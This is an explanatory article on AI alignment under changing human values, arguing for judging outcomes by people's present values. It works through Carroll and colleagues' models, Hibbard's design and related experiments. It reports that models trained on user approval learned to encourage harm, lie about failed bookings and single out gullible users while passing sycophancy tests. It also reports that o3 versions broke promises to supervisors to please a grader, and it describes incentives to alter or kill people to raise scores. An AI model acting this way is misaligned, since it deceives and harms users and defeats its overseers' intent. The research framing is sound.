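# Judging an AI's Decisions by What People Value Now, Not by Values They Come to Hold Later

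## Background: utility functions, indirect normativity and values that change

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence act in line with what people want. Most of its methods treat what people want as fixed. But people change, and an AI that deals with them every day can help to change them. An AI given the task of satisfying people might therefore succeed by making them easier to satisfy. One proposed remedy is to score every outcome, including those in the far future, by the values people hold when the AI decides. This proposal, the current-utility rule for short, has no single author. The computer engineer Wei Dai stated and criticised a version by early 2010, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard formalised one between 2012 and 2015. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analysed a closely related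 one.

### Scoring outcomes

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that a person prefers. Decision theorists use these functions to work out what someone should choose when she does not know what will result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Getting wet has a utility of 0 for her, staying dry but carrying the umbrella 5, and staying dry with her hands free 10. The chance of rain is 60 percent.

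To compare her two options she needs their expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here the sum runs over the outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if she does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. Taking the umbrella gives her a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

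The spacing of the numbers matters as well as their order. Suppose the utilities were 2, 4 and 8 instead of 0, 5 and 10. The ranking of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so she should leave it. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so doubling all the numbers or adding seven to each changes no choice. As a result, one person's 10 has no obvious relation to another person's 10. The same is plausibly true of one person at two dates, if her values have changed in between.

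Utility here measures preference. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham took it to be pleasure or happiness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that decision theorists now typically use "higher utility" to mean only that the person prefers the outcome. A person can prefer an outcome for reasons other than her own happiness, as when a parent would rather die than let a child die. Her utility function today can therefore give a very low number to a future in which she is perfectly content, if she dislikes what would have made her content.

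### Pointing at values instead of writing them down

An AI built to maximise expected utility needs a utility function, but nobody knows how to write one out. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness or fairness, and both are hard to define in full. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay from a blog on AI control, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano grants that some utility function probably describes his own preferences. But he doubts that it has a simple specification, and he does not know one if it does.

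He can still describe the function without spelling it out. He sets the utility of a possible world w equal to how good he would judge w to be after "an idealized process of reflection". The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of approach indirect normativity. It gives an AI a procedure or pointer that determines its goal, instead of writing the goal out. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* page contrasts it with direct specification, and gives the example of a pointer to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

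A will that leaves a house to "my eldest living grandchild" works in much the same way. The phrase can identify an heir whom the writer has never met. Whom it identifies also depends on the date, because the eldest grandchild alive at signing may have died by the time the will takes effect.

The AI need not carry out the reflection or wait for anyone else to. It can estimate the result and, where it is unsure, choose what does best given its uncertainty. Christiano then suggests pointing at his reflective judgement of the AI's possible actions, which are more familiar, instead of whole worlds. Worlds are enormous, and to evaluate them, he writes, we might have to "become very different people than we are today". So a pointer to someone's judgement after long reflection may be a pointer to the values of a person who does not yet exist and who might disagree with the one who set it up. The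 same applies to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) gave what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. The current-utility rule also points to people's values, but it is more modest because it refers to the values they actually have at a stated time, with no idealised thinker in between.

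### When the AI decides, when the outcome happens, and whose values count

Carroll and colleagues open with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells the assistant to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should follow her original request or her current one.

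Suppose Alice makes her first request in January and asks for the burger in March, when the assistant makes its decision. The outcomes of that decision begin with dinner that evening and may include the state of her heart twenty years later. The evaluation date is the moment whose human values the assistant uses to score those outcomes, and neither the time of the decision nor the time of the outcomes determines it. The assistant could score the dinner and the later heart trouble by the values Alice had in January, those she has in March, or those she will have at sixty.

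Suppose that by her January values a March evening scores 8 without the burger and 2 with it, and that by her March values the same evening scores 2 without it and 8 with it. Once the assistant has a utility function, it can use expected utility to decide what to do, but it can't use expected utility to choose between these two functions.

People often have preferences about times when they expect to want something else, so it isn't odd for someone's values in January to count in a decision made on a March evening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes a person who would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow, but who would also, today, rather have two apples in 51 days than one in 50. If she keeps to this pattern, then on day 50 she will want the single apple at once. Her preference today about day 50 conflicts with the preference she will have on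 that day, although she will have learned nothing new about apples.

Carroll and colleagues write R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) for the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to one step, in which the AI takes action a_t and the world moves from state s_t to state s_{t+1}. They call this a "reward function", though it is in effect a utility function over single steps. Because θ and t are separate symbols, the notation can express how a person at one time scores a step that happens at another. For example, it can express how badly someone now thinks of a future in which an AI has manipulated her and she is happy about it.

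We would still seem to need a policy about Alice's changes of mind even if we dropped the extra symbol, treated her state of mind as part of the description of the world, and used a single utility function throughout. A single function can encode any such policy, but someone has to choose the policy first. Carroll and colleagues point out that using a single function can mean two things. It may mean judging each moment by the values Alice holds at that moment, which is already a contestable choice of evaluation date. Or it may leave that choice open, which doesn't solve the problem.

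### What changes when someone changes her mind

The date at which we take people's values matters only if those values really change, and much of what looks like a change of values is something else, such as new information. The table uses the umbrella example to show the difference. The walker first hears a better forecast, while her utilities stay the same. In the last row, the forecast is the original one, but she has the second set of utilities from above, which here represents her tastes after they change.

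| Case | Chance of rain | Utility if wet / dry with umbrella / dry without | Expected utility of taking it | Expected utility of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 0 / 5 / 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Better forecast | 40% | 0 / 5 / 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Different tastes | 60% | 2 / 4 / 8 | 4 | 4.4 |

In both of the later rows she leaves the umbrella at home, and someone who watched her go out could not tell whether her beliefs or her tastes had changed. With the better forecast, only her beliefs have changed. She wanted the umbrella as a means of staying dry, and she now thinks she is less likely to need it. With different tastes, she minds the rain less than she used to, relative to the nuisance of carrying an umbrella.

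Philosophers call a preference extrinsic if it depends on other preferences together with beliefs, and intrinsic if it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how each kind can change. Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities may well stop buying it if she stops believing this. Someone else can grow tired of his favourite mustard and come to prefer another brand without learning anything new about mustard.

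People also change their preferred means to the same goal when circumstances change. If the pool closes, a swimmer who wants to stay fit may take up cycling. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), which surveys research on preferences and bases a proposal for AI on it, cites psychological work on this kind of change.

Alice's March request could come from any of these. Perhaps her doctor has told her that her illness has nothing to do with diet. Perhaps she has noticed that a strict diet makes her binge, and thinks an occasional burger will help her keep to it. Or she may now care less about a long life and more about enjoying her food. In the first two cases the conflict between January and March mostly disappears, because Alice would presumably have wanted the burger in January too if she had known what she knows in March. An assistant can judge by her January values while using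 what she has learned since. The evaluation date makes a real difference only in the last case.

Carroll and colleagues take a similar view of changes in belief and of satiation. A person who does not want breakfast straight after eating it has not obviously changed her values. But they doubt that anyone can cleanly separate such changes from changes in values in practice. Techniques that infer what people want from their behaviour also pick up moods, errors and temptations, so a person who clicks on sensational headlines appears to value them. How to treat beliefs is itself a moral choice. If the AI scores outcomes by what people believe at the time, it may gain by deceiving them. Carroll and colleagues mention that it could instead score outcomes as people would if their beliefs were correct.

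In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that stable preferences, combined with changes in prices, incomes and information, could account for behaviour that looks like a change of taste, such as addiction, fashion and responses to advertising. If that were true of everything people want, the evaluation date would hardly matter, since a person's underlying values would be the same at every date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons to doubt this. Behaviour shifts with hormones, blood sugar and age, and most people remember caring about things as children that they no longer care about. Self-restraint is also hard to explain unless a person's motives can change and she can plan for the change. These points don't refute Stigler and Becker outright, because a model with enough hidden stable preferences can fit a great deal of behaviour, but they make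 it unlikely that a person's preferences stay the same for a whole lifetime.

Kanwal and Tran sort preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence, and they collect evidence that all four change. Surveys across many countries find that values differ between generations according to how secure people were when they grew up. Older people give more weight to close relationships, while adolescents give more to novelty and the approval of their peers. Choosing can also alter a preference. After a hard choice, people tend to rate the chosen option higher than before, mostly when they had no firm preference to begin with. In the story of Alice, her wish for health and her wish for a burger may both be present on the same March evening, one as a commitment and the other as a short-term want, so even specifying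 the date does not give the assistant one clear answer.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tests how far a single reading of someone's values can be trusted. Participants decided which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in factors such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, including the same six shown twice each. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, changed their answer to the same case about 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the case involved many competing considerations. Some participants seem to have simplified their method over time, dropping factors they had weighed at first. For others the variation looked random and may have come from tiredness or inattention.

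Two weeks is too short to say much about how values change over a lifetime, and a choice between imaginary patients has no consequences for the person who makes it. The result is still a problem for the current-utility rule, because the values an AI infers on any one date will be partly noise. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should take account of a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue, but an AI cannot tell the two apart from the choices alone. They ask whether it should then follow the earlier preference, the later one, or neither.

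Over longer periods, the people affected change too. If an AI's decision in 2026 shapes life in 2126, almost everyone living with the result will have been born after the decision. Today's adults might not share their values, which the AI may have helped to form. Evaluating the outcome therefore requires choosing whose values to use, and from what date.

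## Why an AI judged by people's later satisfaction gains by changing them

In May 2007, a user called DanielLC posted a question about preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy people's preferences, on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. Satisfying preferences means making what people want and what the world is like match, and DanielLC asked whether it wouldn't be much easier to change the preferences than the universe.

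Wei Dai, in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, applied the question to a superintelligent AI. Suppose its programmers give it this utility function, where w is a whole history of the world:

U(w) = the sum of w's utilities according to everyone who exists in w

The sum includes people who will exist only if the AI creates them. So the AI might kill everyone now alive and create new people whose preferences are easier to satisfy. The dead would still count, because they also exist in w, but enough satisfied new people would outweigh them. The AI might also persuade us to be more satisfied with the universe as it is.

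One reader who replied to Dai did not mind the persuasion much. This reader argued that there are probably strong limits to how far anyone can persuade people, and that there is a long tradition of advice on learning to enjoy life as it is. Another answered that an AI that ran into those limits would modify us physically instead. A third found it disturbing that an AI might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, but did not worry much about people changing their own. Far more books teach readers to resist short-term temptation than to be content with being fat or poor, which suggests that people mostly want changes that serve their long-term interests.

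The same difficulty arises for any AI that gets its reward from people, whether or not its designers are utilitarians. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) recounts a 2005 discussion by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter of his universal AI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent. Hutter considered the possibility that such an agent would increase its rewards by manipulating or threatening the humans who give them. The designers intend the agent to earn reward by altering its environment in ways that people value, but people are part of that environment, so it can also earn reward by altering them.

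Hibbard's own 2001 proposal was open to this problem. He suggested that an AI should learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that these signs should reinforce its behaviour. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that this might lead an AI to alter humans so that they express more happiness. An illustration in the book shows an AI that earns reward by working for someone and then operates on that person's brain so that the reward comes whether it helps or not. He classes this as a form of wireheading, although the AI alters someone else's brain. The term goes back to a 1954 experiment in which rats could press levers to send current into the reward centres of their own brains, and preferred the levers to food.

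Using a better measure of how someone's life is going than smiles would not remove the problem. Hibbard also considers an AI that builds a detailed model of every person, simulates each of them in a possible future, and asks the simulated person to rate recent experience from 0 to 1. The AI then maximises the average rating. Even if the ratings were sincere, the AI could raise them by altering people, because the ratings would come from people as they would be after it had acted.

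### A model in which the person can change

The usual mathematical model of an AI's decisions, a Markov decision process, consists of states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it by adding the person's possible states of mind, each with its own reward function. The rule for how things change becomes

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

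The model gives the probability of the next state of the world and the person's next state of mind, given the present ones and the AI's action. The AI's action can therefore affect the person's state of mind. An AI that plans ahead in this model can change the person's mind, just as it can change the world, if doing so leads to a higher score.

Their main example is Bob, who initially is not a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the AI can either show him conspiracy material, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state or keeps him there. Original Bob wants the AI never to show him such material, even if he were to become a believer. Converted Bob wants the AI always to show it to him. The two versions of Bob score a single step as follows:

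| Who scores the step | AI shows conspiracy material | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Converted Bob | 100 | −100 |

The scores for doing nothing come from a companion example in the paper's appendix, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's. In it, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her couch. She does not want the nudges when she is tired but is glad of them when she is energised. Some people who object to what happens to Bob will approve of what happens to Diana, even though all the numbers are the same in both examples.

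Whether the AI gains by converting Bob depends on whose scores it adds up. Under what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, Bob scores each step as he is when that step begins. Under final reward, Bob as he is after the last step scores all of them, including the steps that took place before he changed. In their notation, with H for the number of steps, the two totals are

Real-time reward = Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

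Final reward = Σ R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

where both sums run from t = 0 to t = H − 1. The only difference is the subscript on θ. The next table compares an AI that shows Bob the material at every step with one that always does nothing.

| Steps | Real-time: material | Real-time: nothing | Final: material | Final: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 200 | 20 |
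| 3 | 100 | 30 | 300 | 30 |

Under real-time reward, original Bob scores the first step, so the AI loses 100 points by converting him. Converted Bob then adds 100 points at each later step. The total is zero after two steps, and the AI gains from conversion from the third step onwards. Under final reward, the AI gains immediately because original Bob's objection is never counted. Mixing the two actions does not beat the better of the two plans in any row.

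Under real-time reward, a stronger objection from Bob would delay his conversion but not prevent it. Over H steps, showing him the material earns 100H − 200 and doing nothing earns 10H. If original Bob scored the material at −1,000 instead of −100, showing it would earn 100H − 1,100, which is still more than doing nothing once H reaches 13. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases in which the AI can permanently change a person. If the changed person's average score per step, over an endless future, can exceed the best average available without the change, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change. If original Bob's objection were allowed to grow with the number of steps so that it always outweighed the gain, converted Bob could raise his scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

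Having the AI plan less far ahead would protect Bob under real-time reward, but not under final reward, where the AI can gain by changing him even if it plans only one step ahead. Shorter planning can also encourage other kinds of influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait pleases users at first and then leaves them disillusioned with everything the system recommends. A system that looks only one step ahead serves the clickbait, but one that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. This is partly why YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

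### Is Bob better off?

A defender of real-time reward can say that the AI benefits Bob by converting him. Over three steps he scores 100 instead of 30, and if the numbers are right, perhaps the AI ought to convert him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes the scores of Bob's two selves are comparable and can sensibly be added up over time, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. They also construct a case in which real-time reward leads the AI to act against a preference that both of a person's selves share. She would rather the AI did nothing, both in her original state, where she gives 5 to its doing nothing and 0 to its influencing her, and in her altered state, where she gives 25 and 20. Over two steps, doing nothing scores 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing her and then doing nothing scores 0 + 25 = 25, so the AI influences her.

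The gain comes entirely from the altered person's higher scores. Since the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, we can subtract 20 from both of her altered scores, and she still prefers by 5 points that the AI do nothing. Influencing her then scores only 0 + 5 = 5 over the two steps, so the AI leaves her alone. Likewise, if we subtract 100 from both of converted Bob's scores, converting him is never worthwhile under either objective, however many steps there are.

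One could therefore deny in theory that the AI's gain means anything, but an AI that learns from clicks or ratings gets numbers that are already on one scale. It counts each click as one, whether it comes from original Bob or converted Bob, and adds them up.

### How closely real systems fit

Carroll and colleagues compare their objectives with how companies and researchers train AI. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a higher reward) come closest to real-time reward. Their reward is usually engagement, such as a click, and users click on what they want at that moment.

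On one reading, training on human feedback, the standard way of making language models helpful, comes closest to final reward. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. People judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. Flattery, an air of authority and the omission of awkward facts may all raise its score.

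Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these matches are loose. The match for human feedback depends on treating each token, a word or piece of a word, as a separate step that might shift the reader's preferences, which they admit stretches the idea somewhat. If a step is a whole reply, the same training looks more like maximising the reward of a single step while ignoring later ones. The people who compare the answers are also often paid annotators, so the model gains by swaying people who may not be the ones who later use it.

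Even a good match requires some idealised assumptions. The AI must have enough information to identify the rater's state of mind, different people's minds must change in the same way, and the training must cover the people and situations that the AI will meet later. Without these, the AI learns a reward that mixes judgements by different people in different moods. Carroll and colleagues expect that this reward would still create influence incentives, though ones harder to analyse.

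They also note that most recommender systems now in use do not plan ahead by reinforcement learning, but pick whatever scores best at that moment. This is only partly reassuring, because the score may be a long-term measure, such as how long the user will keep watching in that session. If a company keeps retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations, then under mild assumptions the system ends up making the same choices as one that plans over the whole session.

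### Experiments on training that rewards approval

Experiments can test whether training actually finds the behaviour that scores best in this arithmetic. Williams, Carroll and colleagues did so in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards the replies users had liked best and away from those they had liked least, then ran another round. The conversations lasted one or two turns and began from about 128,000 different prompts.

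There were four settings. In the therapy setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated encouragement highly. In the booking setting, the ticket-buying tool failed where users could not see it, and they tended to give low ratings to a model that admitted the error. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. In the political setting, the model could infer users' opinions from their questions and win approval by agreeing.

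Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The model encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with political views, however extreme. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks of whatever the undecided users were considering, which led many more of them to go ahead.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2 percent of the therapy users responsive to harmful encouragement. Background details hinted at which users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and which were independent. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the susceptible 2 percent and kept giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

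Attempts to train the behaviour away had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the training material. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to avoid bad ratings by talking users out of travelling instead. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

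These experiments are stronger evidence that a model can learn to exploit people's ratings than that it will learn to change what people value. The therapy users already wanted to do the harmful thing, and the booking users were deceived. Only the advice setting resembles Bob's case, because the model influences what an undecided person does and then benefits from that person's satisfaction, and Williams and colleagues call that setting unrealistic. They used no real users, though they cite a study from the same year in which training on real people's feedback taught models to mislead their evaluators. They got similar results with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by 2026 standards. When they tried to optimise over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much, so the slow conversion that scores well under real-time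 reward remains largely untested.

We also can't tell from a high score what a model has learned to pursue. It may do what its developers intended and earn approval as a result, or it may pursue the approval itself. The two look identical as long as the grader, the automated process that scores outputs during training, rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart by training two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other's described the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that pursues honesty for its own sake, or pursues what its developers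 want, should not break more promises because the grader rewards finishing the task.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time when it had read that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24 percent when it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The gap is more informative than either figure alone because both sets of documents had lowered the early version's rate of promise-breaking, perhaps by making honesty more salient in general.

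Tests on coding style gave a similar result. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers on neutral matters such as single or double quotation marks, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it correctly identified that authority.

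More training of the same kind may not remove the tendency, because a model that predicts its grader correctly earns as much reward as one that does what its developers intend. But Højmark and colleagues studied coding tasks and a single o3 training run, with software as the grader, and they did not measure changes in people. The result still matters for Bob's case because it means we can't count on a trained model to ignore what its grader rewards when this conflicts with what its developers want. If the grader's score stood for people's later satisfaction, a model of this kind might well change people to raise it, if it could. Whether it could is a question for studies of AI persuasion.

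## The rule stated exactly: today's values applied to every future outcome

An AI gains by changing people only if its score depends on what the changed people want. The current-utility rule removes that dependence. An AI that follows it takes the action a with the highest value of

V_now(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U_now(w)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes w, P(w | a) is the probability of w if the AI does a, and U_now(w) is the utility of w by the values people hold when the AI decides. Each w is a whole future history, so U_now also scores events long after everyone now alive has died. The rival formula takes its values from inside the outcome:

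V_later(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U_w(w)

U_w stands for the values people have in w. The AI can raise V_later by making people like whatever future they get. This doesn't raise V_now unless people already want the AI to change them in this way.

In *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, Dai extends the rule to a whole population by defining U′(w) as the sum of the utilities that everyone who exists at the time of decision assigns to outcome w. The sum leaves out people whom the AI might create later, so the AI gains nothing by replacing us with people who are easier to please.

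Carroll and colleagues analyse a version for one person that they call initial reward. The person as he is at the start scores every step:

Initial reward = Σ R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Bob's original values determine the score at every step, so each step of conspiracy material loses the AI 100 points, and planning further ahead never makes it worth converting him. But the formula doesn't include where his original values came from. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the AI began, the AI would score 100 points a step for keeping him that way.

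Researchers have used the same idea to stop an AI from tampering with its own goals. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with proposing that an agent evaluate simulated futures by its current reward function. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) lists several others who have worked on the idea, including Hibbard.

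In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) describe an AI that plays chess by typing its moves. It discovers that it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the AI judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, typing the command is its best option. It has no such reason to type the command if it judges the future by its present utility function and foresees that it would stop trying to win after the change. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the power to self-modify is harmless only if the AI meets both of these conditions.

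The AI also needs to predict how people will behave after their values change. Suppose that Bob, once converted, would convert his brother. Original Bob would presumably hate that, but the AI can count it against converting him only if it predicts what converted Bob will do. People's later values therefore affect P(w | a), the probabilities of different futures, but have no part in U_now.

### A cure or a rewiring

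Suppose a painful disease has become common. The AI can try to cure it, or it can try to rewire people so that they enjoy having it. If an attempt fails, nothing changes, and everyone rates that outcome 0. People today rate the cured world 8, as do the people who will live in it. The rewired world's inhabitants rate it 10, but people today find the idea horrifying and rate it −50.

| Action | Chance of success | Present people's score for success | Later people's score for success | V_now | V_later |
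|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure | 70% | 8 | 8 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Rewire | 90% | −50 | 10 | −45 | 9 |
| Do nothing | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The AI rewires people under V_later but tries the cure under V_now. Under V_later, rewiring scores higher than the cure as soon as its chance of success is more than four fifths of the cure's, so progress in brain surgery makes the AI more dangerous. Under V_now, making rewiring more reliable lowers its score, and even a method that worked one time in ten would score −5, which is less than doing nothing.

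V_now also avoids comparing people's scores with those of their altered selves, which was a problem in Bob's case. If we subtract 5 from the rewired people's score, V_later for rewiring drops to 4.5 and an AI using V_later picks the cure, but V_now doesn't change. An AI that serves many people must still compare one person's scores with another's.

The formula doesn't forbid the AI from changing people. If people today assigned a value of 12 to a treatment that would free addicts from their cravings, and it worked as often as the cure, the AI would choose the treatment over the cure. The rule can also give an AI less welcome reasons to influence people's values.

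A drawing by Hibbard shows a man holding a syringe of an addictive drug and imagining his life as an addict. He sees that he would neglect his health, family, friends and work, so he refuses the drug. The drawing illustrates a different point, about AIs that interfere with their own observations. But the man reasons as the rule requires, because he judges the addict's life by what he cares about now and not by how much the addict would enjoy the drug.

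### How Hibbard's design obtains people's scores

The example assumed that the AI already had U_now. People can't write it down, because they know too little about their own values. In one experiment that Hibbard cites, researchers asked men which of two women's photographs they preferred, then sometimes secretly handed them the other one. Many of the men explained why they had chosen a photograph they had rejected. Hibbard thinks an AI should learn values from a large record of human behaviour, much as translation software works better when it learns from real usage than when it follows linguists' rules. But this is circular, because only a powerful AI could learn values that well, and such an AI is unsafe until it has learned them.

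Hibbard's answer is to build two systems. The first only learns a model of the world, including the people in it. It looks for the model q that maximises P(h_m | q) × φ(q), where h_m is the record of everything it has observed, P(h_m | q) is the probability of that record if q is correct, and φ(q) is how probable q was before any evidence. To learn what happens when an AI acts, it needs a record that contains actions, but he does not want it to act, so separate assistants act instead. Each assistant talks to one person and never to the other assistants, so none can build a model of society.

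Hibbard proves that the first system will report its model accurately. The system makes no plans and does not predict the effects of its report, and the record is complete before it reports, so a false report could not improve its score. The assistants are a weaker part of the design. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, an earlier and shorter account, describes them as safe, human-level AIs, and anyone who could build those in large numbers would already have solved a good part of the problem.

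The second system acts in the world and uses the model to score possible futures. It does so as follows:

1. It runs the model forward to a possible future.
2. It takes a second copy of the model and stops it at the present. This copy contains a simulation of each person with her present values.
3. It connects the two copies. One simulated person explores the sights and sounds of the future, and chooses what to look at.
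4. She gives that future a score from 0 to 1. Because the model involves chance, the system considers many possible runs of this interview and averages her answers, weighted by their probability.
5. It repeats this for everyone on a list of people, D, and averages their scores.

In the flawed version of this design, the simulated people rated their own recent experience. Connecting two copies of the model lets Hibbard separate the date of the judges from the date of the life they judge. The utility function that results has three arguments:

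u(h_m, h_x, h′)

The first, h_m, is the record from which the AI learned its model. The second, h_x, is the history up to the evaluation date, so it determines which versions of the people act as judges. The third, h′, is the possible future that they score. Hibbard's equation 7.13 then sets the judges' date to the present:

u(h_m, h′) = u(h_m, h_m, h′)

Suppose the AI decides in March whether to order Alice's burger. Then h_m ends in March, h′ may run until she is sixty, and the judge is a simulation of Alice as she is in March. If h′ were in the middle position as well, the judge would be Alice at sixty, and the AI could gain by changing her before then.

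Scoring from 0 to 1 limits each person's influence, and Hibbard compares this limit to "one person, one vote". Someone who gives every future the same score has no effect on the AI's choice. In the disease example, if the rewired world and the cure were the worst and best futures available, present people could score them 0 and 1 and give 0.86 to a failed attempt, and the AI would still choose the cure. The shared range makes people's scores only roughly comparable, and Hibbard concedes that there is no rigorous basis for adding them.

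He also considers the political philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst off, which here would mean maximising the lowest score. One inconsolable person could then keep the lowest score down whatever the AI did. Hibbard instead applies a curve to each score that rises less steeply as the score increases. With the curve f(x) = (3x − x²)/2, for instance, raising one person's score from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.135 to the total before averaging, while raising another's from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.065. The AI therefore has more reason to help people who dislike their prospects, but still has some reason to help everyone else.

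The list D needs protection too. It contains the people alive when the second system starts, and the system's designers can write it out. Listing instead everyone alive in the future the AI is scoring would again reward the AI for creating people who are easy to please.

Removing people can also raise an average. Suppose three people score a future at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for an average of 0.6. If the list excluded dead people, the AI could expect to raise the average to 0.85 by killing the third person. Hibbard therefore keeps dead people on the list and gives them a score of 0. Killing the third person would then lower the average to about 0.57.

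This zero applies to people who are dead at the evaluation date, whether or not they would be alive at the time of the outcome. When the evaluation date is the present, everyone on the list is alive and can give a high score even to a future in which they have died. Hibbard thinks the AI must reset the evaluation date as time passes. The zero then becomes relevant, because some people on an old list will have died by the new date.

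Hibbard says that no computer in this universe could calculate his equations exactly, so a real system would have to approximate them, for example by sampling possible futures. He also notes that his judges see a future without living in it. The design is still useful as a definition because it specifies whose values count, as of what date, and which future they apply to.

### Whose expectations?

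The rule "maximise people's present expected utility" is incomplete until we specify whose probabilities to use in the expectation. Suppose that, besides the 70 percent cure, there is a herbal remedy that almost never works, and that success with either is worth 8 to people today. The table gives each treatment's expected utility under three sets of probabilities.

| Treatment | AI's probabilities | People's beliefs before the AI acts | People's beliefs after the AI acts |
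|---|---|---|---|
| Cure, which the AI describes honestly | 70%, so 5.6 | 20%, so 1.6 | 70%, so 5.6 |
| Herbal remedy, which the AI oversells | 5%, so 0.4 | 60%, so 4.8 | 95%, so 7.6 |

Like the formula at the start of this section, Hibbard's design combines the AI's probabilities with people's utilities. Hibbard points out that voters in a democracy must predict a policy's results as well as value them. In his design, the AI makes the predictions and people only have to say how much they like the predicted outcomes. This makes sense if the AI forecasts better than people do, as Hibbard assumes a very capable one would. It also means people have to trust forecasts they may be unable to check.

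One could instead combine each person's utilities with that person's own probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows why people might agree to this. Two people own a robot that will divide a cake that neither they nor the robot has seen yet. Each person gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from the whole. One is 90 percent sure the cake is red, and the other is 90 percent sure it is green. If the robot promises the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each person expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to an equal split worth 20. A robot that used its own probabilities and thought both colours equally likely would expect the bet to give each person only 15, so it would split the cake.

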